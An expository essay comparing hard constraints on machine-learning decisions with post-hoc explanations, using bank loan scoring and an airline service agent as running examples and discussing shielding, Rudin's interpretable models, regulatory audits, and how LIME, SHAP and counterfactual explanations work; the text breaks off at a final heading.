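# Limiting Machine-Learning Decisions in Advance or Explaining Them Afterwards

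## The steps of a machine decision and the two places to intervene

A machine-learning program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such software to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and companies have begun to let it deal with customers directly. The people who run these systems often cannot explain a given result or predict the result for an untried case. The two broad remedies are to ask for an explanation of each decision after the system has made it, or to limit in advance what the system may decide, so that it cannot make certain decisions whatever the model computes. These remedies act at different steps in the process, so it helps to go through those steps first.

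### A loan and a cancelled booking

Suppose a bank receives a loan application. The input is the applicant's file, which lists her income, debts and payment history. A model turns the file into a score, such as a 12% probability of default. The score becomes a choice only when the bank applies a selection rule, perhaps "refuse anyone above 10%". An action follows (a refusal letter) and then an effect (no loan). Edwards and Veale (2018) note in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that the applicant cannot easily find out whether someone entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances next time, let alone prove that the system discriminates against her.

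One organisation can produce the score and another make the choice. The German credit agency SCHUFA used algorithms to produce scores, but the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* points out that lenders, not SCHUFA, granted or refused credit. The law separates these steps less sharply than engineering does. The European Union's Court of Justice held that EU rules on automated decisions can cover the score too. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023), the rules cover a score if it makes the person ineligible in practice.

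The second example is an airline's service agent. It runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and it can call tools, which are small programs that read or change the booking database. The setting comes from a test suite that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to measure how well such agents follow company policy. A later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes the airline's full policy. The agent may cancel a booking if at least one of four things is true:

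- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- it is a business-class booking;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must pass the case to a person, regardless of the above. The policy also warns the agent that the cancellation tool does not check these rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) explain in *Reason Less, Verify More* that the tool may confirm that the reservation exists and then mark it as cancelled. So if the model proposes cancelling an uninsured economy ticket bought a month ago, the tool cancels it even though the policy forbids this.

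| Step | Bank | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The application file | The conversation, the policy text, the booking record |
| Model output | A probability of default | Probabilities over next moves: cancel, refuse, hand over to a person |
| Selection rule | A cut-off | Take the likeliest move, or draw one at random according to the probabilities |
| Action | A refusal letter | A call to the cancellation tool |
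| Effect | No loan | The database lists the booking as cancelled |

The airline column simplifies how a language model makes its "move", which is a tool call. The model assigns probabilities to fragments of text and builds the call one fragment at a time.

### Where each remedy acts

Suppose that for the uninsured customer the model gives "cancel" a probability of 0.7, "refuse" 0.2 and "hand over" 0.1. A system that takes the likeliest move cancels the booking. Now add a set C(x) that holds only the moves the policy allows in situation x. The system then picks

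a = argmax p(a | x), over the options a in C(x),

that is, the likeliest move among the permitted ones. "Cancel" is not in the set, so the agent refuses. The model still leans towards cancelling, and nobody has had to find out why. This is a hard constraint: a condition that the decision procedure cannot violate, because some component removes or replaces the violating options before any of them takes effect.

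That component can act before or after the system chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both positions for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its "shield" either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the learner's choice if it is unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) treats the two as one design problem, because the same underlying strategy yields both. In a language model, the list of permitted options becomes a mask over text fragments. For tool calls, Reddy and colleagues use a gate, a fixed test that uses the proposed call and the database to allow or reject the call before it runs.

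The airline example already has some hard constraints. Yao and colleagues built part of the policy into the tools, so a call with a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile returns an error and changes nothing. They left other rules to the agent. For example, the free baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin class, but the tool accepts the agent's figure for how many bags the customer must pay for.

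A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method or text supplies after the model has made it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the most common form as a second model that should replicate most of the first one's behaviour. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. In the bank's case, the result might be a note that missed payments weighed most heavily. In the airline's case, someone asks the agent why it cancelled the booking, and it writes a paragraph after the booking is already gone. The paragraph may still help somebody reverse the cancellation or repair the system, but those are new decisions with their own inputs and effects.

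A loan officer might read the explanation after the model has made its choice but before the letter goes out. The explanation can then change what happens to the applicant, but only because the officer has the power to hold the letter back. The officer can stop only the bad letters they recognise.

### Hard and soft constraints

Robotics has the most exact vocabulary for how tightly a constraint binds. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, express a safety rule as a quantity c that must not rise above zero. For a bank that wants repayments to stay below 40% of income, c could be the yearly repayment minus 0.4 times yearly income. They then distinguish three levels:

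- **Hard:** c ≤ 0 at every step.
- **Probabilistic:** Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, so the rule holds with at least a stated probability. With p = 1 this is the hard level again.
- **Soft:** c ≤ ε, where ε is an allowance of zero or more, and the system pays a penalty whenever ε is above zero.

At the soft level, the system counts a penalty against an oversized loan but still approves it if the expected profit is larger than the penalty.

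An instruction is also a soft constraint, even though it involves no arithmetic, because it makes violations less likely but still possible. The airline policy reaches the agent as a document in plain English, so every rule that the tools do not check is soft for the agent, however firmly the airline means it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the terms differently in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, calling a constraint hard when compliance is mandatory and soft when it leaves room for discretion. Their distinction is about how much a rule matters, whereas the robotics one is about what the machinery can do. A rule can therefore be hard in their sense and soft in the robotics sense, as the cancellation rule is.

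*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a car crash, and soft constraints where the rule expresses a preference or the system can recover from a violation. Hard constraints also require an accurate model of the system and some tolerance for excess caution. Even then, a system can violate a hard constraint if the information being checked is wrong or incomplete. If the database wrongly lists a flight as not yet flown, a perfect check on the database will still allow the cancellation.

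### Writing the rule down

A hard constraint needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system may do, in a form that a machine can check. Alshiekh and colleagues define a specification as a set of allowed traces, where a trace is the whole sequence of a system's inputs and outputs. A specification can therefore cover order and timing as well as single acts. Their examples include a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre and a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

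*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) writes the airline's policy as code. Two of its clauses concern eligibility to cancel. One denies the call when the agent has looked up the reservation and none of the permitted grounds applies, and the other denies it when the reservation includes a flight that has already flown. The code needs more care than the English policy, which is a few lines long and reads as if it were complete. For instance, the first clause does not cover a reservation that the agent never looked up, so the duty to look it up requires a separate clause. The insurance condition is harder still, because the reason for cancelling comes from the customer, while cabin class and booking time are in the database. A program can check that the customer gave illness as the reason, but not whether anyone is ill.

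A specification can also be too strict. A rule that blocks every cancellation will stop all the forbidden ones, but it will also make the agent useless to a business traveller whose plans have changed. Permissiveness measures how much acceptable behaviour a constraint still allows. Alshiekh and colleagues ask for "minimum interference", meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour. A rule against all economy-class cancellations would fail that test because it would also block acceptable ones, such as a cancellation by a customer who booked an hour ago.

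### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The corresponding question for explanations is whether they are true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision. A program that has learned to write explanations from human examples will produce plausible ones, but nothing in how it is built ensures that they are faithful.

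Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain it either. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, but that rule would be a false account of how the first model makes them.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore judge faithfulness by proxies, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. It adds that different proxies rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be faithful in every case, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models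 and inputs.

### Training and interpretable models

Training a model to behave better can make forbidden actions less likely, but it does not rule them out. A developer can penalise forbidden cancellations during training, or have people rate the agent's conversations and reward the better ones. Either may work well. Suppose training lowers the probability of "cancel" for ineligible customers from 0.7 to 0.001, and the agent chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. It would still make about a hundred forbidden cancellations in 100,000 such requests. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes methods that put safety into the training objective as soft constraints because the agent remains free to try every action. The same survey considers human feedback error-prone for rules that are conditional, as the cancellation rule is, or that seldom come up. It says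 the main advantage of the soft approach is that it doesn't require an explicit model of the environment.

Interpretable models, a related approach, are simple enough that a person can read the computation itself as the explanation, as with a short list of if-then rules. Rudin wants them used in place of opaque models with explanations attached, and describes them as "constrained in model form". This kind of constraint limits the model's internal structure, whereas a hard constraint limits which decisions the system can output. A six-line rule list can still refuse a loan that it should have granted, even though anyone can read the rules. Placing a hard constraint on an opaque network's output prevents the forbidden choice without making the network easier to understand. The two kinds of constraint sometimes overlap. For example, requiring that a credit model's estimate of default risk never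 fall when missed payments rise makes the model a little easier to understand and also rules out certain outputs.

Whether a model counts as interpretable also depends on the reader. The handbook entry *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* gives the example of a decision tree, which is transparent in principle but needs to be small and have a reader who knows the subject. Jacovi and Goldberg add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other.

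The bank can take this third route because its data come as a table of meaningful quantities, but the airline mostly cannot. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's objections to after-the-fact explanation but points out that her remedy assumed a free choice of model, and no one can swap a language model for a decision tree. Leonelli would instead make the decision with a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and probabilities that experts draw up beforehand, and use the language model only for the wording.

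### Where the two approaches come from

Explanation methods developed alongside the predictors they explain. Rudin traces research on the subject to at least the early 1990s, and distinguishes between black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to follow and those that a company keeps secret. European law developed a similar demand separately. Edwards and Veale write that the Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing of their data, though hardly anyone litigated it. Interest revived with the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, whose preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, although its binding articles on automated decisions do not.

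Constraints come from fields where engineers had to vouch for a machine before switching it on. In control engineering, supervisory control theory dates from the 1980s and treats a plant as a source of events, some of which a supervisor can prevent. It aims to compute a supervisor that prevents as little as the specification allows. Computer security already had a similar device, the reference monitor, which *Science of Security Historical Perspective* credits to James Anderson's 1972 work. The monitor takes control at every event that matters to a policy and halts the program if the event would violate that policy. The logical languages in which Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules came from program verification, the study of how to prove that software meets its specification.

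*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce exactly those policies that forbid some bad event and whose violation it can recognise from what has happened so far. It can enforce "Never cancel an ineligible booking" but not "Every customer eventually gets an answer", because an answer could always still come later.

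## The argument for limiting decisions instead of explaining them

The argument for limits is about preventing harm. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc explanation comes after the model's choice, and often after the harm.
2. Explaining an option does not stop the system from taking it.
3. For a complex model, nobody can be sure that an explanation is faithful.
4. People can check whether a system's outputs stay within a limit without understanding the model.
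5. So where people can specify a harm in advance, a limit on outputs controls it better than an explanation does.

The philosophical paper *AI and the path to envelopment* recommends confining AI systems to physical or virtual "microenvironments" instead of requiring them to be transparent, because some beneficial uses of AI depend on black boxes. A fenced cell around a factory robot would be a physical microenvironment.

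### Explanations that arrive in time

An explanation can come before any harm is done. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends that systems explain each decision in real time so that people can step in and correct it. But the power to stop a decision is itself a limit, like a loan officer's power to hold back a letter, and the explanation helps people use that power well.

Explanations of test cases are a harder problem for the argument. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She believes that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have revealed the fault. Developers who find such a fault early can fix the network before it hurts anyone, and nobody would have thought to write a rule against the word "portable". The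 claim about timing is therefore true of explanations of live decisions, but not of those that developers use in testing.

### Explanation and permission

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which has a section called "Explanation Is Not Authorization", describes a system in which an agent must declare what it intends to do before it can use a tool. A server compares the declaration with the user's request, the policy and the proposed call. A false declaration can lead the server to block the call, but a convincing one cannot get a forbidden call through. The server, rather than the explanation, removes the option, and it does not check whether the declaration reflects the model's real reasons.

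A limit works only if it covers every route to the option it is meant to remove. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) warns that companies mostly check outputs after the fact, and that a wrapper around the system fails if it misses a path. For example, a gate on the cancellation tool would not stop a forbidden cancellation if the airline's agent could also write directly to the booking database.

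### Simple explanations of complex models

Rudin doubts that an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation that matched the model's computation completely would be the model, and people could use it instead of the original, while a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which an explanation with no error has to be as complex as the model. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that computes the explanation or the model. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader judging a single case cannot know whether the explanation is right for that case.

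Some philosophers reply that useful explanations are often false in places. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that natural scientists distort their theories on purpose, as when a physicist leaves out air resistance. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) uses the same reasoning against Rudin, but requires that users know where and how the explanation departs from the truth. A physicist knows when air resistance matters, but a loan applicant who reads that missed payments weighed most heavily does not know where that explanation misdescribes the bank's model. This defence therefore suits a scientist who studies a model at length better than someone who has to judge one decision. Even for science, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends only a weak version, in which a faithful description of a reliable model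 gives some understanding of the subject without explaining it.

Contrary to the premise that nobody can be sure, people can be sure of something, but only after they have established a limit on the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines two common kinds of explanation. One describes how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and the other gives a nearby input that would have changed the decision. Both are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they become informative once someone knows that the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

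### Checking outputs without opening the model

An examiner can use the loan terms, the applicant's income and the decision to check whether a bank keeps yearly repayments below 40% of income, whatever kind of model produced the score. A harm such as a difference in approval rates between two groups appears only across many applicants, but the examiner can still measure it from the outputs if the records are accurate.

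Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, attribute to Robbins the objection that if people can already write down what makes a decision acceptable, they do not need machine learning. They reply that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on college grades and an entrance test, and still need data to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. A limit requires people to specify even less, since it only rules out certain decisions and leaves the model to choose among the rest.

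### Harms that nobody listed

The argument covers only harms that people can specify. The forum post *Constraint based safety has a ceiling* contrasts rules of the form "do not do X" with checking, before any action, whether it is irreversible, high-impact or poorly understood. Such checks could stop harms that no list mentions. They count as limits because they come before the action takes effect, but it is difficult to turn "poorly understood" into a test that a machine can run.

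United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* argues that even the statistically best decision may be unjust when nobody can give reasons for it, challenge it or take responsibility for it. Limits cannot meet this objection. The 40% rule prevents one kind of bad loan, but an applicant whom the bank refuses for some other reason may still want to know why, and the argument for limits doesn't settle what the bank owes her.

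### Rudin's alternative

Rudin agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable, but she concludes that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. That is practical only if readable models are not much less accurate. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The most accurate models were simple ones that the team had improved by studying the results and correcting the data.

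Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest, which requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, learned this alternative from data:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
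- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

The short list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. The list also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the 130-entry COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. A judge can see at once that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

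She proposes two possible rules for governments. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

A readable model has an advantage over a limit on outputs, because people can find faults in it that nobody listed in advance. The CORELS list is readable, but it still predicts arrest for every male defendant aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and a court that uses it has to decide separately whether that is acceptable.

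Rudin's claim about accuracy also has critics. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, share her view of post-hoc explanations, which they call "insincere-by-design", but they say that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to acknowledge this loss of accuracy openly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* objects that interpretable models are also simplifications, in their case of the world rather than of another model. That is true, but it is a different kind of error. The CORELS list may be wrong about who will be rearrested, but it correctly describes how the prediction was made.

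### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues want to replace explanation with justification. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which are what moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their view, explanation methods are meant to reveal motivating reasons but usually fail to, while a justification needs only normative ones. They compare justification to the work of an appeals court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to find out what went on in the judge's mind.

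Babic and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. A patient called Tom is low in the queue and demands to know why. A list of coefficients from a second model would not give him a good reason. He needs an argument about how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long each patient can expect to live, and what must never count, such as race. Outsiders can judge the queue in these terms without inspecting the algorithm. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which the first 50 patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. They find this hard to justify, but allow that someone might defend it if a lottery had produced it. They leave open whether the queue should be judged by the process or the outcome.

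A second case shows that transparency is not enough to make people trust an algorithm. A simple, open allocation algorithm weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less. Conversely, people trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it works, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it.

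This supports the premise that people can assess decisions without understanding the model. It gives less support to acting in advance, since Babic and colleagues expect justifications generally to come after the decision and doubt that machines should produce them. But once a surgeon has transplanted the kidney into someone else, a finding that the queue was unjustifiable comes too late to help Tom. If people have already agreed on a principle, they can build it into the system as a limit. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge an exception to the comparison with appeals courts. If the trial judge took a bribe, the real motive matters however good the stated reasons are.

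### A regulator and a lender

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use an economic model to argue that Rudin's remedy can be wasteful. In their model, a lender wants a credit score that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. A regulator also cares about something else, such as equal treatment of groups or losses in a recession, but cannot take in the whole of a complex score. The regulator has two options:

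- allow only a simple linear formula with a few variables, which the regulator can control completely;
- allow any score, but audit it by fitting a linear regression to it on a few variables, and accept it only if the regression coefficients have the required values.

Blattner and colleagues call the regression an "explanation" of the score. The regulator examines it before the lender uses the score on anyone.

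Let L be the score that the lender would ideally give an applicant and R the score that the regulator would prefer. With the simple formula, the regulator gets the best linear approximation to R and loses whatever that approximation misses. With the audit, the lender meets the required coefficients and otherwise keeps to L, so the regulator loses only the part of the disagreement, L − R, that the audit misses. The regulator therefore does better with the complex score exactly when

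min E[(L − R − b·z)²] < min E[(R − b·w)²].

Here z is the audit variables, w is the variables in the simple formula and E is the average over applicants. Each side of the condition uses the coefficients b that make it smallest. In words, the complex score is better when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal score. This condition applies when the two parties want different scores for the same population. If they agree on the scores but care about different populations, and the lender's population includes everyone the regulator cares about, a flexible model suits them both and simplicity only reduces accuracy.

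One of their examples concerns home-equity credit lines, and invented numbers make the condition easier to see. Suppose the two parties disagree only about credit lines, which are unrelated to the other variables, and neither the audit nor the simple formula includes them. The lender's complex score adds 10 points for a credit line, and the regulator would add 6. The complex score is then off by 4 points and the simple formula by 6, so the complex score is better. If the regulator would instead subtract 3 points, the complex score is off by 13 and the simple formula by 3, so the simple formula is better. An audit that includes credit lines removes the disagreement in both cases.

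Their second theorem generalises this point. The best audit uses the variables that best capture the disagreement, whereas many standard explanation tools select those that best summarise the model overall. Blattner and colleagues compared the options on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables. Each audit and each simple formula used five variables. The regulator wanted smaller gaps between majority and minority applicants, and the lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

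| Credit score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

Both audits led to more accurate scores and smaller approval gaps than either simple formula did. The regulator's simple formula still had the smallest gap in average scores.

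These results are evidence against a general requirement to use simple models, but much weaker evidence against limits, because the audit is itself a limit. The regulator rejects any score with the wrong coefficients before anybody applies for a loan. The regression also describes the score as a whole, so it would not tell an applicant why the lender refused her. If group membership is available, the best audit in this model fixes each group's average score and leaves everything else to the lender, which is in effect a limit on outputs. The theorems assume that the regulator knows how the data are distributed and that the regression correctly describes the lender's score.

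### Rules on inputs, fitted models and outcomes

The audit belongs to the middle of three stages at which a rule can apply, according to Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*:

- An ex-ante rule applies before training, such as a ban on using race as an input or a requirement to use a simple model.
- An ex-interim rule applies to the fitted model before deployment, such as a requirement that a lending model pass a stress test.
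- An ex-post rule applies to outcomes after deployment, such as a penalty for harm that the system has caused.

A regulator can also check a rule later than the stage it governs. For example, it might look for banned inputs only after a lender's decisions turn out to be unequal, which saves effort but lets the harm happen first. Gillis and colleagues see the middle stage as a special opportunity with algorithms, because a human loan officer's policy often does not exist in a testable form before the officer starts work.

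They illustrate the trade-off with a lender who can use a risky or a conservative lending rule. The risky rule is worth 5 to the regulator in good times and −1 in bad times, while the conservative rule is worth 2 in both. Three times out of four, the training data suggest good times, which then follow with probability 2/3. Otherwise, the data show that bad times are certain. The lender prefers the risky rule whatever the data show.

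With no regulation, the regulator's average payoff is 2. Banning the risky rule also gives 2, because the ban prevents the gains in good times as well as the losses in bad ones. A heavy penalty for bad outcomes gives 2 too, because the lender then always uses the conservative rule. A regulator who reviews the lender's choice before deployment can allow the risky rule when the data look good and forbid it otherwise. The average payoff is then ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75, minus the cost of the review.

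The poor result for penalties depends on their size. Gillis and colleagues note that a lighter penalty would lead this lender to make the choice the regulator wants, but that it could fail if good times sometimes followed bad data, because the lender might then gamble on good times.

In this scheme, a hard constraint on outputs is an ex-ante rule if people can write it without seeing the training data. "Never cancel an ineligible booking" is such a rule, but "Do not lend too riskily" is not, because what counts as too risky depends on the data. Gillis and colleagues think ex-ante rules make most sense when examining models and outcomes is expensive, or when the conflict is over something simple, such as which inputs a firm may use. The argument for fixing limits in advance is therefore strongest for harms that people can describe before they see any data, since other harms require someone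 to examine the fitted model.

It follows from logic that explaining an option leaves it available, and from mathematics that a simple explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere. The rest of the argument depends on evidence about how inaccurate explanations of actual models are, how often harm occurs before anyone can act on the explanations, and how reliably checks on outputs catch violations. Whether a limit is the better choice also depends on how much acceptable behaviour it blocks.

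## How explanations are produced and what they reveal

How wrong an explanation can be depends partly on the method that produced it. Most methods for explaining a single decision change the input, record how the output changes, and summarize the results in a form people can read, all without looking inside the model. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all work this way, but they measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

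### LIME fits a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME on the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply close to one case. To explain one prediction, the program:

1. splits the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of an image;
2. makes thousands of altered copies by removing random parts (or, for a loan file, by drawing new values);
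3. runs the model on every copy;
4. gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original;
5. fits a short linear formula to the model's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The formula g minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², summed over the copies z,

where f(z) is the model's output for a copy and π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D(z) from the original. Someone has to choose the width σ. A small σ confines the description to cases almost identical to the applicant's, and a large one covers more cases less accurately. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. In the bank's case, one of them might mean that each missed payment adds two points to the predicted risk, which holds, at best, for files much like hers.

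LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw only the 94% accuracy would probably have trusted the classifier. As with the word "portable" on the X-rays, the explanation came early enough for someone to repair the model before it did harm.

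Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. If the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the original case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The program can at least measure how badly the formula fits the copies and report this to the user.

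### SHAP divides a prediction among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP's central formula from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In SHAP, the players are the features in the applicant's file, and the winnings are the difference between her score and the average score.

For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have values from other people's files. With no features in S, this is the average score. With all of them in S, it is the applicant's own score. The SHAP value of feature i, out of a full set F, is

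φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

The term in square brackets is what feature i adds to the expected score once the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected score when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the applicant's features one at a time.

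Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only SHAP values meet three conditions. The values plus the average score must equal the applicant's score. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its value must not fall. They also showed that LIME's linear fit would produce SHAP values if it used one particular set of weights instead of its usual ones, which are chosen by judgement.

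An exact calculation is rarely possible, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore tests a sample of them. It also usually treats the features as independent when it fills in values from other people, so it may have the model score a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that LIME has the same weakness. In both methods, the model's scores for impossible applicants affect the explanation.

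### Two scorers with the same SHAP values

Even exact SHAP values can leave questions open, as a small example shows. Suppose a bank considers only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has savings. Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have savings. One applicant has both. The bank might use either of two scorers.

| The applicant has | Strict scorer | Graded scorer |
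|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of them | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

The strict scorer's average score is 1/4. Among people with a job the average is 1/2, and the applicant's own score is 1. The job therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes after the savings. Its SHAP value is the mean of these, 3/8, and the savings have the same value.

The graded scorer's average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1)/4, which is again 1/4. Among people with a job, the average is 3/4. This time the job adds 1/2 if it comes first and 1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, again 3/8. The SHAP value for savings is also 3/8.

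The applicant gets the same score and the same explanation from both scorers. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores 0.4 or more, and she loses her job. The strict scorer gives her 0, so the bank refuses her, while the graded scorer gives her 0.5, so the bank approves her. A reader therefore can't predict from "3/8 for the job" whether the bank would approve her without it.

The SHAP values do narrow down the possible scorers. Any scorer that gives her a score of 1, with a SHAP value of 3/8 for each feature, must give the same score, a, to everyone who has just one of the two features, and −2a to those with neither. The strict scorer has a = 0 and the graded one has a = 0.5. She needs to know a, but the SHAP values don't determine it.

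LIME would give different coefficients for the two scorers, but those coefficients depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose it makes copies by switching features from yes to no. If only the closest copies count, each feature gets a coefficient of about 1 under the strict scorer and 0.5 under the graded one. If all four combinations count equally, the coefficients are 0.5 under the strict scorer and 1 under the graded one, so the strict scorer now seems to depend less on the job than the graded one does. Both pairs of coefficients correctly describe the same two tables, at different widths.

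### Counterfactuals look for the nearest case with another outcome

The applicant's question was about what would happen if something changed, and counterfactual explanations address this directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a case, a program starts from the applicant's file x and searches for a file x′ that solves

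min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the score she wants and d measures how far the new file is from hers. The program raises λ step by step, which increases the penalty for missing the target, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. The division stops the program from treating a change of one pound like a change of one year. Using a sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

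Several distance measures were tried on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-test score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39. Using ordinary squared distance, the change found to give this student an average prediction was a grade average of 1.5 with almost the same test score. Using the recommended distance, it was a test score of 34 with the same grade average. For another student, squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which nobody can have.

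The same experiment showed that the network treated students differently by race. For the two Black students in the example, the nearest case with an average prediction had a higher test score and was white. For the white students, race stayed the same, so a white student who saw only their own explanation could easily have concluded that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depends on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision is independent of it.

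"Nearest" may also have several reasonable meanings. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 25-year-old earning €25,000 who could get a different decision either by earning €40,000 more and being ten years older, or by being 70 on the same income. The second option is the smaller change if measured by the number of features changed, because only age differs. An organisation that can choose among many valid explanations can pick one that suits it, and outsiders will find this hard to detect.

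### When an explanation rules something out

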